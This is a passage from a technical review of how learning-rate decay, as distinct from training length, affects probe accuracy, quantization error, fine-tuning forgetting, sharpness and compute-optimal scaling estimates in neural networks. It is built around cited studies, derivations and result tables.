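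The two probes give every class the same score on every input. The same argument works in reverse, so the best unpenalised linear probes at the two checkpoints perform equally well.

The loss can rise sharply. If $M=-I$, for example, every activation in the last layer changes sign. The refitted probe flips its weights and is as accurate as before. But the network's next-token scores change from $Uh$ to $-Uh$, where $U$ is its output matrix, so the token it previously ranked least likely now ranks first.

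*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) examines the same invariance in measures that compare two networks. Measures with this invariance ignore the scale of directions in activation space, so a direction with tiny variance counts as much as a dominant one. They also give every representation the same result once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. Linear probes have a related problem when there are more neurons than labelled examples. A probe can then usually fit its training labels perfectly in many ways, and the scale of the activations influences which fit the optimizer finds. The equality above is therefore reliable only when there is enough labelled data to determine a single best fit.

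### Noise in the weights

A high learning rate makes the weights bounce around during training, but a saved checkpoint has a single set of weights, so their displacement is the same for every input. This distorts the activations consistently rather than adding random noise, and a probe refitted to that checkpoint can often correct for the distortion.

For a linear layer with an invertible weight matrix $W$, the correction is complete. If the layer's input is $a$, its output is $h=Wa$. Adding a displacement $E$ to the weights gives

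$$(W+E)\,a = (I+EW^{-1})\,h ,$$

which is again a linear change and, except by coincidence, an invertible one.

Nonlinear layers are different. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, use a pattern made of three nearby directions, in which the middle one has a different label from the outer two. A simplified version places three inputs at $u=-1$, $0$ and $1$. Two neurons compute

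$$\max(0,\,u-0.5) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\,-u-0.5).$$

The two neurons' outputs sum to 0.5, 0 and 0.5 at the three inputs, so a linear probe on the neurons can pick out the middle input. If a displacement adds 1.6 to the constant inside each neuron, both neurons become active at all three inputs. Their outputs are then straight-line functions of $u$, so no linear probe can get more than two of the three inputs right.

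But if only one of the two neurons moves, a refitted probe still gets all three inputs right. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so noise would have to displace nearly all the relevant ones to hide a property completely. This suggests that probes are less sensitive to weight noise than the loss is, although a property that depends on a few delicately arranged neurons could be an exception.

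A researcher can check for hidden properties of this kind by averaging the weights of several nearby checkpoints from a constant-rate trunk and fitting a probe to the averaged network. Averaging removes much of the noise without lowering the learning rate, so a higher probe score would suggest that noise was hiding the property. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) compares averaging with learning-rate decay in image classifiers and finds averaging slightly but consistently better. It also notes that lowering the learning rate, together with switching off weight decay, may lead to a different solution. Averaging therefore isolates the effect of noise better than lowering the rate does.

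Networks with batch normalization store running means and variances of their activations. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that weight averages over long windows failed until they recomputed these stored values.

### Activation scale and the probe's settings

Many probes include a penalty on large weights, and for those probes an invertible change can affect the score. Ridge regression, the simplest case, chooses $w$ to minimize

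$$\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w h_i)^2 + \lambda w^2 .$$

If the activation $h$ has mean zero and variance $v$, the solution is

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(h,y)}{v+\lambda/n} .$$

Without the penalty, the denominator would be $v$, so the penalty multiplies the probe's output by $v/(v+\lambda/n)$. With $\lambda/n=0.1$, this factor is 0.91 when the variance $v$ is 1 and 0.5 when $v$ is 0.1.

A smaller output doesn't necessarily reduce a probe's accuracy. If the probe separates two equally common classes by the sign of its output, halving the output doesn't change any predictions. If one class is more common, shrinking the output pulls predictions toward that class. Shrinkage can also reduce accuracy when the probe has to balance one activation against another.

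For example, let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $z$ be an unrelated quantity that is $+3$ or $-3$, with all four combinations equally common. One neuron carries $y+z$. Another carries $z$ alone, scaled to variance $v$. An unpenalised probe can subtract the second neuron from the first and recover $y$ exactly. With the ridge penalty on both weights, the output is proportional to

$$y + \frac{\lambda/n}{v+\lambda/n}\,z .$$

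The share of $z$ that remains is one minus the ridge factor. When $v=1$, the output is $y+0.09z$. The unwanted part is never larger than 0.27, so every answer is correct. When $v=0.1$, the output is $y+0.5z$. The unwanted part now has size 1.5, so the answer is wrong whenever that part and the label have opposite signs. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the second neuron still carries exactly the same information, at about a third of the size.

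Training a probe for a fixed number of steps can have a similar effect without any penalty. Suppose a probe with uncorrelated inputs starts from zero weights and takes $t$ gradient steps at rate $\alpha$ on half the mean squared error. A weight on an input with variance $v$ then reaches $1-(1-\alpha v)^t$ of its final value. After 300 steps at a rate of 0.01, that is 95% for $v=1$ and 26% for $v=0.1$. The probes in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, which trained for a fixed 50 epochs, could be sensitive to activation scale for this reason.

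The choice of penalty affects whether two networks count as similar. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity measures amount to the average agreement between linear regressions fitted to the two networks, and that different measures correspond to different penalties.

The usual remedy is to standardise the activations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this for its linear probe, a logistic regression with a penalty coefficient of $10^{-4}$, by rescaling each coordinate with the mean and standard deviation of the inputs the probe is fitted on. In the example with $y$ and $z$, this would return the second neuron's variance to 1 and restore the probe's full accuracy.

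Standardising rescales each neuron separately, though, so a direction that spans many neurons can still have low variance. It is therefore worth also retuning the penalty at each checkpoint, using the same range of candidate values (including some near zero) and the same validation procedure each time. If a fall in the curve disappears after standardising and retuning, the probe's settings caused it.

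There is some evidence that the end of the learning-rate schedule affects the spread of activations. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, measured effective rank, defined as

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value's share of the total. It is high when the activations spread evenly over many directions. They trained models of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, with cosine schedules that ended at 0, 1% or 10% of the peak rate. The effective rank of the last layer's activations declined as the final rate went up.

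A fuller decay was thus associated with a more even spread, which on average should help a penalised probe. A late fall in accuracy would require a less even spread, or at least a shrinking of the particular directions that carry the property. Increasing the number of training tokens had no consistent effect on effective rank, but the larger token budgets also used larger batches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token count. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such geometric measures only between models with matched training settings.

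### Weight norms and the effective learning rate

The schedule also influences how large the weights become. In *Experiment 950*, Marin, an open language-model project, trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Two used cosine schedules, with peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0003. The third also peaked at 0.001, with a schedule labelled linear in the write-up's setup and WSD in its results. The size of the final weights closely tracked the sum of the learning rates over the run. The third model had the largest weights, but all three finished with very similar loss.

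Marin ran the experiment because an earlier WSD model had been hard to fine-tune. Over four fine-tuning runs per model, the WSD model averaged 0.57 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, while the two cosine models averaged 0.88 and 1.10. Marin concluded that larger weights make fine-tuning harder. This is plausible, but the scores are very low and overlap between models, and three models are too few to separate the effect of weight size from the effects of everything else the schedule changed.

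The link between schedule and weight size is more relevant to probing. Marin attributes the similar losses to the network's normalization layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them. A probe that reads activations after such a layer should also be unaffected by a uniform change of scale. A probe that reads them before the layer may get larger activations, and a fixed penalty on the probe's weights would then matter less. This is an inference, because Marin measured neither activations nor probe scores.

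Large weights also slow the rate at which features change. If a layer's weights have norm $\rho$ and a normalization layer cancels their scale, a step of plain stochastic gradient descent turns the weight vector by an angle proportional to

$$\frac{\eta}{\rho^2} .$$

One factor of $\rho$ comes from the gradient, which shrinks as the weights grow. The other arises because a step of a given length turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds a similar squared term for a network with one hidden layer, and concludes that larger weights need a larger learning rate to change activation patterns by the same amount. AdamW rescales the gradient, which removes roughly one of the two factors and leaves $\eta/\rho$.

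This "effective" learning rate can decline on a trunk where the nominal rate is constant. If the weight norm grows by 40%, the effective rate drops by about 29% under AdamW and by nearly half under plain gradient descent. This slow decline could lower a probe's score. A researcher can check for this by recording each layer's weight norm and seeing whether it grows while the score falls.

Weight decay, which limits the norms, can also change probe scores. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that language models pretrained with more weight decay had higher linear-probe accuracy, averaged over two text-classification tasks. It is an open question whether the weaker shrinkage during a short cooldown affects probe scores.

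### Patterns that high and low rates favour

Li and colleagues proved that the learning rate can determine the order in which a network learns patterns. Their data contained two kinds of pattern. One was linear, meaning a straight line could separate the classes, but it was noisy and took many examples to learn. The other was the three-point pattern described above, which has little noise but needs a nonlinear rule. A two-layer network trained at a high rate learned the linear pattern first and the three-point pattern only after the rate dropped. A network trained at a low rate from the start quickly learned the three-point pattern, then learned little about the linear one from examples that contained both.

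They found similar behaviour in an image classifier. They added a small, easily memorised patch to some CIFAR-10 training examples. About 64% of the examples had both an image and a patch, 16% had only a patch and 20% had only an image. The network with the low learning rate learned to use the patch almost at once. Its accuracy on clean images was 70%, compared with about 83% when it trained on the full dataset without patches. The network with the high learning rate did not use the patch until its learning rate fell at epoch 30.

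If a probe looked for something like the patch, its score would probably rise after decay. A fall is harder to get from this theory. Li and colleagues had to show that their network keeps the linear pattern while it learns the other one, and they did so by bounding how many neurons switch on or off for a given input after the rate drops from $\eta_1$ to $\eta_2$. Apart from constants and a small extra term, the share is at most

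$$\sqrt{\eta_2/\eta_1} .$$

For a hundredfold cut, this is about 10%. In their model, decay adds a pattern without removing the earlier one.

In *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) took the related view that a high initial rate keeps a network from memorising noisy data and decay helps it learn complex patterns. On an artificial dataset, most of the gain after each cut in the rate came from the more complex patterns. They argued that such patterns should also transfer less well to other data, and tested this on a ResNet-50 image classifier whose rate dropped twice during training on ImageNet. At the end of each stage, they froze the network and trained a new classifier on its features for each of four other datasets, which is much the same as probing. The table shows the accuracies in percent.

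| Dataset | Before decay | After first cut | After second cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (training task) | 54.01 | 69.33 | 75.91 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 74.10 | 79.79 | 81.95 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 58.11 | 63.95 | 66.09 |
| MIT Indoors (scenes) | 61.34 | 67.54 | 69.78 |
| Sketch250 (drawings) | 64.34 | 64.58 | 64.18 |

Only the score on the drawings, the data least like ImageNet, rose and then fell. The other three scores rose after both learning-rate cuts. The drop on the drawings was 0.4 points, small enough to be noise. Later stages also had more training, so even a larger drop would leave the cause uncertain.

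Later work complicates the idea that high rates favour easy patterns. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) held the weight norm fixed, so the nominal rate was also the effective one. In their artificial data, each of 16 features was enough on its own to classify an input. Networks trained at low rates relied a little on all of them. Networks trained at rates just above the point where training stops converging specialised in a few, and still favoured those few after further training at a low rate. At still higher rates, networks became worse at learning any feature.

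In CIFAR-10 images, the same range of rates favoured medium-fine detail over background colour and coarse shapes. Sadrtdinov and colleagues take this as evidence that a high rate may favour complex features if they are more useful for the task. However, they measured the effect of features on the network's own output, so a probe might still have been able to detect a feature that the network did not use.

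*Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) studied networks that represent each weight as a product of several factors. With a stepped learning-rate schedule, the high-rate phase made these networks sparse, but they generalised well only after the rate fell.

Nearly all of this work concerns small image classifiers or artificial data, and most of it predicts that decay adds patterns. The closest result for language models is Wen and colleagues' finding that their constant-rate run did slightly better than the decaying run on near-certain names. That was a difference in predictions, not in what a probe could read. To test for a shift between patterns, a researcher could probe several properties of differing difficulty at the same checkpoints. If decay favours some patterns at the expense of others, some scores should rise while others fall.

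### When decay discards or moves information

Once a lower learning rate lets the network fit finer details, further updates may overwrite features that no longer help it predict its targets. These updates may also move information about a property to another layer or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

The most relevant evidence comes from Morales-Brotons and colleagues, who trained image classifiers with a cosine schedule. They also kept a running average of the weights, which did not affect training. They froze the averaged network from an earlier point in the run and the ordinary network after the learning rate had decayed to zero, then fitted linear classifiers to each for a different dataset. For a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet and tested on CIFAR-100, the linear classifier reached 57.78% accuracy with the averaged network and 52.77% with the decayed one. The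 averaged networks also did better in the other three pairings of datasets.

The five-point gap is large, and it is in the direction we would expect if decay makes features less general. But the averaged network had also trained for fewer epochs, and averaging may have benefits of its own. A difference in activation scale could also have contributed, because each linear classifier trained for a fixed 50 epochs. The result is consistent with decay removing information, but it does not show that decay did so.

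In the same study, Morales-Brotons and colleagues do attribute one rise and fall to the schedule. When they trained on CIFAR-100 with about 40% of the labels wrong, the averaged network's accuracy on clean test images peaked at 65.15% at epoch 100, while the learning rate was still high, then fell to 55.5% by the end. By then, the ordinary network had memorised all the wrong labels. They say the averaged network memorised labels because the rate fell, not because training continued. These accuracies are for the network's own output, so a refitted probe's accuracy might have fallen less. The result is still a useful precedent because the falling rate made the network worse even though weight averaging had already removed much of the noise.

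In both the language model and the image classifier that Belloni and colleagues studied, weight updates were much larger while the learning rate was constant than during the cooldown. A cooldown therefore seems more likely to adjust existing features than to rebuild them, but even a small adjustment to a layer can lower a linear probe's score.

One can test whether the network lost the property or rearranged it by probing every layer before and after the cooldown and adding a modestly nonlinear probe, with a control task to measure how much the probe learns by itself. If the property reappears in another layer or under the nonlinear probe, the cooldown rearranged it. If every probe's accuracy declines, the network has probably lost some of the property, though a more flexible probe might still recover it.

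### Predicted curve shapes

The explanations lead to different curves, which the table compares for two simple cases. In the first, noise from a high learning rate hides a property that the network has learned. In the second, learning-rate decay removes the property or makes it harder to read. Both cases assume that the network learns the property early and that longer training does no harm of its own. The table's entries are deduced from these assumptions, not from experiments.

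| Phase | If noise hides the property | If decay removes the property |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Rises with learning, but may peak and dip as the rate nears its maximum | Rises with learning |
| Plateau at constant rate | Rises or stays level | Rises or stays level |
| Cosine decay | Rises, even late in the run | Rises while learning dominates, then falls |
| Cooldown | Rises quickly | Falls |
| Re-warming after decay | Falls quickly, then rises again at the next cooldown | Stays low at first and recovers only if the network relearns the property |

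During warmup, the score can peak if the noise grows faster than the network learns. The peak would come very early in most large runs. In the first phase of LLM-jp-4's training, for example, warmup was less than 0.1% of the steps, so widely spaced checkpoints would miss the peak. Kulkarni and colleagues used warmups of 10%, which would make a peak easier to see.

Re-warming is the most informative phase because probe accuracy should respond to it differently in the two cases. However, Wen and colleagues suspect that a long time at a low learning rate does hidden damage, which would explain why performance drops on re-warming after a cosine schedule but not after a short WSD decay. If probe scores behave similarly, a long cosine tail could remove more of a property than a short cooldown.

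Hidden progress alone can explain a late rise, or an early peak as warmup ends, but not a late fall, because a falling learning rate should then uncover the property. For the schedule to cause a late fall, decay must remove or rearrange the property, shift the network toward other patterns, or change the activations in a way that doesn't suit the probe's settings.

If noise does hide the property, a late fall is stronger evidence against longer training than it looks. In the toy equation $A=a+bx+cr$, hidden progress makes $c$, the effect of the learning rate, negative. The falling curve fixed only the difference $b-c=-8$, so if $c=-4$, then $b=-12$. Longer training, or something that changed along with it, would be lowering the score by 12 points per run while decay raised it by 4.

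## Quantization and fine-tuning effects first attributed to training length

Researchers have already had to separate the effects of training length and learning-rate decay on two other quantities that change across checkpoints: how much a language model degrades when its weights are stored at low precision, and how much it forgets during fine-tuning. Early studies attributed both changes to the number of training tokens, but later studies traced much of the effect to decay. In a dispute over scaling laws, by contrast, researchers first suspected decay, which turned out to matter little.

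### Quantization error and token count

Laboratories usually train language models with 16 or 32 bits per weight. Quantization rounds the finished weights to a coarser set of values, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. At 4 bits, for example, a weight can take only 16 values, with a separate scale for each small group of weights. GPTQ, a popular method, chooses the rounded values so that each layer's outputs on sample text stay close to the originals. The rounding still raises the loss by an amount called the quantization error.

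Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how quantization error depends on the amount of training data. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, with a separate run for each token budget, and then quantized the finished models. The error grew roughly as a power of the ratio of tokens to parameters. For small models with large token budgets, it could grow faster than the loss before quantization fell, so more training data made the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data compress more information into their weights, so any change to the weights does more harm.

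Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, came to the same conclusion from saved checkpoints. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and quantized them to 2, 3 and 4 bits. For $D$ tokens, $N$ parameters and $P$ bits, the best fit for the error was

$$\Delta = \frac{0.017\,D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}} .$$

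In Ouyang and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of training tokens raises quantization error by about 44%. They used the formula to predict severe damage from 2-bit and 3-bit quantization in models trained on 100 trillion tokens, and proposed using quantization error to measure how fully trained a model is.

The Pythia models used a cosine schedule, so the learning rate fell as the token count rose within each run. The last checkpoint in the study came from step 98,000 of 143,000, when the rate had fallen to about 30% of its peak. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the weights changed less and less between neighbouring checkpoints, and took this as a sign that a nearly finished model relies on fine numerical detail. A falling learning rate also shrinks these changes, whether or not the model has much left to learn.

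But decay can't explain all of the growth. The 12-billion-parameter model's 3-bit quantization error became noticeable after about 100 billion tokens, when the learning rate was still about 78% of its peak. In the smaller models, the error became noticeable much earlier, when the learning rate was even higher.

### Quantization error at constant learning rate and during cooldown

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed the error through the training of several open model families, including some with WSD schedules. They measured it relative to the original loss:

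$$\frac{L(\hat W)}{L(W)} - 1 ,$$

where $W$ are the original weights and $\hat W$ the quantized ones.

The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 11 trillion tokens. Its quantization error rose quickly at the start of training, then stayed nearly flat for roughly 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate decayed, the error jumped. A 1.3-billion-parameter model from the OpenSci project, trained on 1 trillion tokens, followed the same pattern.

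The relative error exaggerates the jump slightly. Because the original loss falls during a cooldown, the relative error would rise even if quantization added the same amount of loss as before. But a 5% fall in the original loss would raise the relative error by only about 5%, far too little to explain a spike.

In the OLMo 2 models, the error grew gradually during a long cosine decay and then sharply during a short, steep linear decay. The linear phase also switched to higher-quality training data, so these runs alone can't show which change was responsible. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues write that the learning rate itself "may not directly cause this degradation", although they see a link with how the model is optimized. Other changes also affect the error, since in SmolLM3's later stages, training on long texts lowered it and a further stage aimed at reasoning raised it.

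To control for such changes, they trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They kept the learning rate constant in the main run and decayed it in separate branches at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. The quantization error jumped during each decay and ended at a similar level every time, although the last branch had trained on almost seven times as much data as the first. The pattern was similar with two other quantization methods.

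This is much stronger evidence than the SmolLM3 curve. A jump that appears only in the branches must come from the cooldown. Because all the branches end at about the same level, the amount of earlier training can't matter much at this scale. The length of the cooldown is unclear, because the paper gives it as both 1,900 steps and 10% of the run, but 1,900 steps is about 1% of the full 190,000.

The error rose slightly on the trunk. Learning-rate decay can't explain this, so training length may have a small effect of its own. The effective learning rate might also have declined as the weights grew.

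### Why finished cosine runs of different lengths may not match

The main criticism of Ouyang and colleagues is that they compared checkpoints from different phases of a learning-rate schedule. This criticism is harder to make against Kumar and colleagues, who used a separate run for each training budget and quantized the model at the end. Their models had all reached the same phase, but the error still grew with the number of tokens.

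Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated this experiment with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. With cosine schedules, the error rose noticeably with the token budget, as it had in the earlier experiment. With WSD schedules, it rose more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. The WSD models could also reach lower ordinary loss, so worse training alone does not explain their smaller error.

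One possible reason is that a longer cosine run spends more steps at a very low learning rate. If the cosine decays to zero, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of the run, which is about 0.3 billion tokens in a 1.5-billion-token run and about 5 billion in a 26-billion-token run. With a WSD schedule that decays linearly to zero over the last 10% of the run, the rate is that low for only the last 1%. Two finished cosine runs are at the same point in the schedule, but they can have had very different amounts of low-rate training.

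This explanation is an inference from the shapes of the schedules and is probably incomplete. In one comparison by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, a cosine run with a much higher peak learning rate had lower quantization error and lower ordinary loss than the WSD runs. Quantization error seems to depend on the whole history of the learning rate, including its peak.

Higher peak learning rates consistently gave lower quantization error when the number of training tokens was kept the same, and a peak of 0.003 did better than 0.001 at similar ordinary loss. The ordering was the same for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 250 billion tokens at four different rates, where the learning rate was then decayed over another 50 billion tokens in each run. Since the models in each comparison had trained on the same amount of data, training length can't explain the differences.

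### Sharpness during decay

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think quantization error rises during decay because the weights move into a region where the loss is more steeply curved. A short calculation shows why this would matter. Suppose each weight shifts by an independent random amount $\delta$ with mean zero and variance $\nu^2$. The slope of the loss then has no effect on average, and the expected increase in loss is approximately

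$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\delta^\top H\,\delta\big] = \tfrac12\,\nu^2\,\operatorname{tr} H ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $\operatorname{tr} H$, its trace, is the sum of its eigenvalues. If the trace doubles, the same random shift does twice as much damage. Rounding errors aren't independent random shifts, especially with a method as selective as GPTQ, so this is only a rough model of quantization.

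In the 160-million-parameter runs, the trace stayed level at the constant learning rate and rose abruptly during each cooldown, much as the quantization error did. Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, also rose in every cooldown. It had risen once before, early in the constant phase, but the other eigenvalues stayed small that time. During decay, all 25 tracked eigenvalues increased.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found further evidence for this in loss maps of models trained with different peak learning rates. They plotted the loss on a plane through the final weights, an earlier checkpoint and the quantized weights. At lower learning rates, quantization moved the weights a shorter distance but raised the loss more, because the loss basin was steeper.

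They also tested whether large gradients cause the quantization error. Gradients tend to grow near the end of training with AdamW, and a modified optimizer, AdamC, reduces this growth. AdamC made almost no difference to the error, although it also changed the size of the weights. Large gradients alone are therefore an unlikely cause.

Theory gives a reason to expect sharpness to rise when the learning rate falls. In the two-dimensional valley, each step multiplies the distance to the river by $1-\eta\gamma$. If the curvature $\gamma$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights move away from the river. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions, and halving the rate doubles the curvature at which training becomes unstable. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that sharpness under ordinary gradient descent tends to climb to about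 $2/\eta$ and then stay near that value. Language models train with noisy gradients and adaptive optimizers, so it is uncertain how closely they follow this rule.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

The fine-tuning effect has a similar history. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, on examples of helpful answers. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on standard benchmarks. Afterwards, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

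They recognised that the learning rate had also fallen between these checkpoints. To remove this problem, they trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on budgets of 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own cosine decay to zero. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). The rise was larger for models trained on more tokens. With enough noise, perplexity after the noise was added first fell and then rose as the token budget grew. Perplexity followed the same pattern after fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

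Springer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why training length alone could have this effect. They analyse a two-layer linear network with $m$ inputs and $m$ outputs that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $a$ lowers the loss by $a^2$. But the feature also gives noise in the weights something new to damage, and with noise of variance $\nu^2$ this adds about $2m\nu^2a$ to the loss. The net change is

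$$2m\nu^2 a - a^2 ,$$

which is positive once the remaining features are weaker than $2m\nu^2$. From then on, more training makes the noisy network worse. The learning rate never decays in this model, so decay isn't necessary for the effect, at least in a simple network.

The small-model experiments are therefore evidence for an effect of training length, but they have the same weakness as those of Kumar and colleagues. Every run ended at the same phase of its learning-rate schedule, but the longer cosine runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiments can't separate the effect of those steps from the effect of extra data.

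### Forgetting and sharpness at SmolLM3's cooldown

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that decay makes a model sharper, and that a sharper model forgets more during fine-tuning. Computing the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is too expensive for models with billions of parameters, so they use a proxy:

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb E_{x,\epsilon}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta+\epsilon}(\cdot\mid x),\; p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

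Here $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model's distribution over next tokens after the text $x$, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, added to every weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the noise changes the predictions, and is zero if they stay the same. The proxy closely followed the true sharpness over training in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, which is small enough that the true sharpness can be computed.

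For small noise, the proxy is closer to a trace than to a largest eigenvalue, because the noise perturbs the weights in every direction at once. It is also very similar to the noise test that Springer and colleagues used. Both groups found that trained models become more sensitive to noise in their weights, and they disagree mainly about the cause.

Rofin and colleagues measured the proxy during the training of five models and found that it generally rose as the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, both trained with WSD schedules, the proxy stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during the cooldown.

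Next, they fine-tuned checkpoints for 500 steps on the same helpful-answer data and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on six general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, forgetting tended to be greater for later pretraining checkpoints. In SmolLM3, it jumped when the pretraining learning rate began to decay.

They also measured how far fine-tuning turned the model's activations. For a given layer, let the rows of $Q_{\text{base}}$ be the $k$ perpendicular directions along which the original model's activations vary most, and let $Q_{\text{FT}}$ be the same for the fine-tuned model. The mean principal angle is

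$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{FT}}^\top\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value, the cosine of the angle between a pair of matched directions. With $k=1$, this is simply the angle between the two models' main directions of variation. It is zero if the two sets of directions span the same subspace and $\pi/2$ if the subspaces are perpendicular.

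At all four plotted SmolLM3 layers, the angle caused by fine-tuning was about the same for every checkpoint from the constant phase, but rose sharply for checkpoints from the cooldown.

The fine-tuning learning rate has a similar effect. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model to the same loss, the copies trained at higher rates forgot more and their activations rotated further. Within a single update, the rotation angle grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while each increase in step size improved the loss by less. Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the fine-tuning rate.

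A fixed fine-tuning rate may be relatively larger for a checkpoint whose learning rate has decayed than for one whose rate hasn't. Using the same rate for both could cause some of the jump in forgetting, much as a fixed penalty can make a probe less accurate when the activations change scale. Retuning probably wouldn't remove the whole effect, since Springer and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each OLMo-1B checkpoint and still found that the later ones did worse.

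### A failed check on causation

Rofin and colleagues also tried to produce the rise in sharpness. They took a SmolLM3 checkpoint from step 3,800,000 and trained two copies for another 2,000 steps. The first copy used the original constant learning rate throughout, while the second used it for 1,000 steps and then decayed it linearly to zero over the next 1,000. They expected sharpness to rise only in the second copy, but the two curves were similar, and both seemed to fall slightly.

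They suggest that replacing SmolLM3's own training data with a different dataset may have disturbed the result, and that 2,000 steps may have been too few. The short decay used about 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly a trillion in SmolLM3's original cooldown. The two runs took more than 50 hours on four GPUs, and they did not extend either run.

Such a short test is weak evidence against the original pattern, but it is their only direct intervention. In the main text, they argue that a laboratory chooses when the cooldown starts, so a jump at that moment suggests a causal link, but in the limitations section they write that they "technically cannot claim causality". The second statement is more accurate for SmolLM3, where other parts of the training recipe could have changed at the same time.

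Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues started cooldowns from several points in one training run of a 160-million-parameter model, and sharpness rose each time. This is good evidence that decay raises sharpness in that model. For models with billions of parameters, the evidence is still mostly that the two happen at about the same time. It is also uncertain how much of the extra forgetting comes from sharpness and how much from other effects of decay.

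### Scaling laws and a smaller role for decay

In the debate over scaling laws, researchers blamed the learning-rate schedule early on. The question was how to divide a computing budget $C$ between a larger model and more training data. If the best model size grows as

$$N^*(C) \propto C^{a},$$

then a larger exponent $a$ favours bigger models. Kaplan and colleagues estimated $a=0.88$ in 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it at about 0.5. With ten times the compute, the earlier estimate calls for a model 7.6 times as large and only about 1.3 times as much data. The later one increases both by a factor of about 3.2.

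Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier study erred by not matching its learning-rate schedule to each token budget. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch et al., 2024) confirms that a cosine run stopped before its schedule ends understates what a model can achieve with the data it has processed.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They reproduced the earlier result, then made one correction at a time. The table shows the exponent after each change on two web-text datasets.

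| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the cost of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Matching cosine decay to each budget | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer, with a constant rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Matching the learning-rate decay to the budget changed the exponent by only about 0.03, and the final setup reached roughly 0.5 without any decay. Porian and colleagues conclude that decay is not essential to the later scaling law. Warmup mattered more. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in the original setup, so some small models reached their best token budget before it ended.

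The order of the corrections could affect how much each seems to contribute, and these models were much smaller than the largest in the 2022 study. But the final result is clear enough at this scale, because a constant learning rate reproduced the law that supposedly depended on decay.

Decay mattered so little here because the checkpoints being compared all came early in the schedule. The 2020 schedule decayed over 131 billion tokens, but the best budgets in the reproduction were all below 10 billion, by which point a cosine has lowered the rate by less than 1.5%. The learning rate was still near its peak for every model, so comparing them was reasonably fair even though each had a higher loss than it could have reached. Matching the decay to the budget lowered the loss substantially, and this benefit grew with compute. A schedule can therefore change every measurement substantially with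 only a small effect on the trend across them.

### From weight sensitivity to decodability

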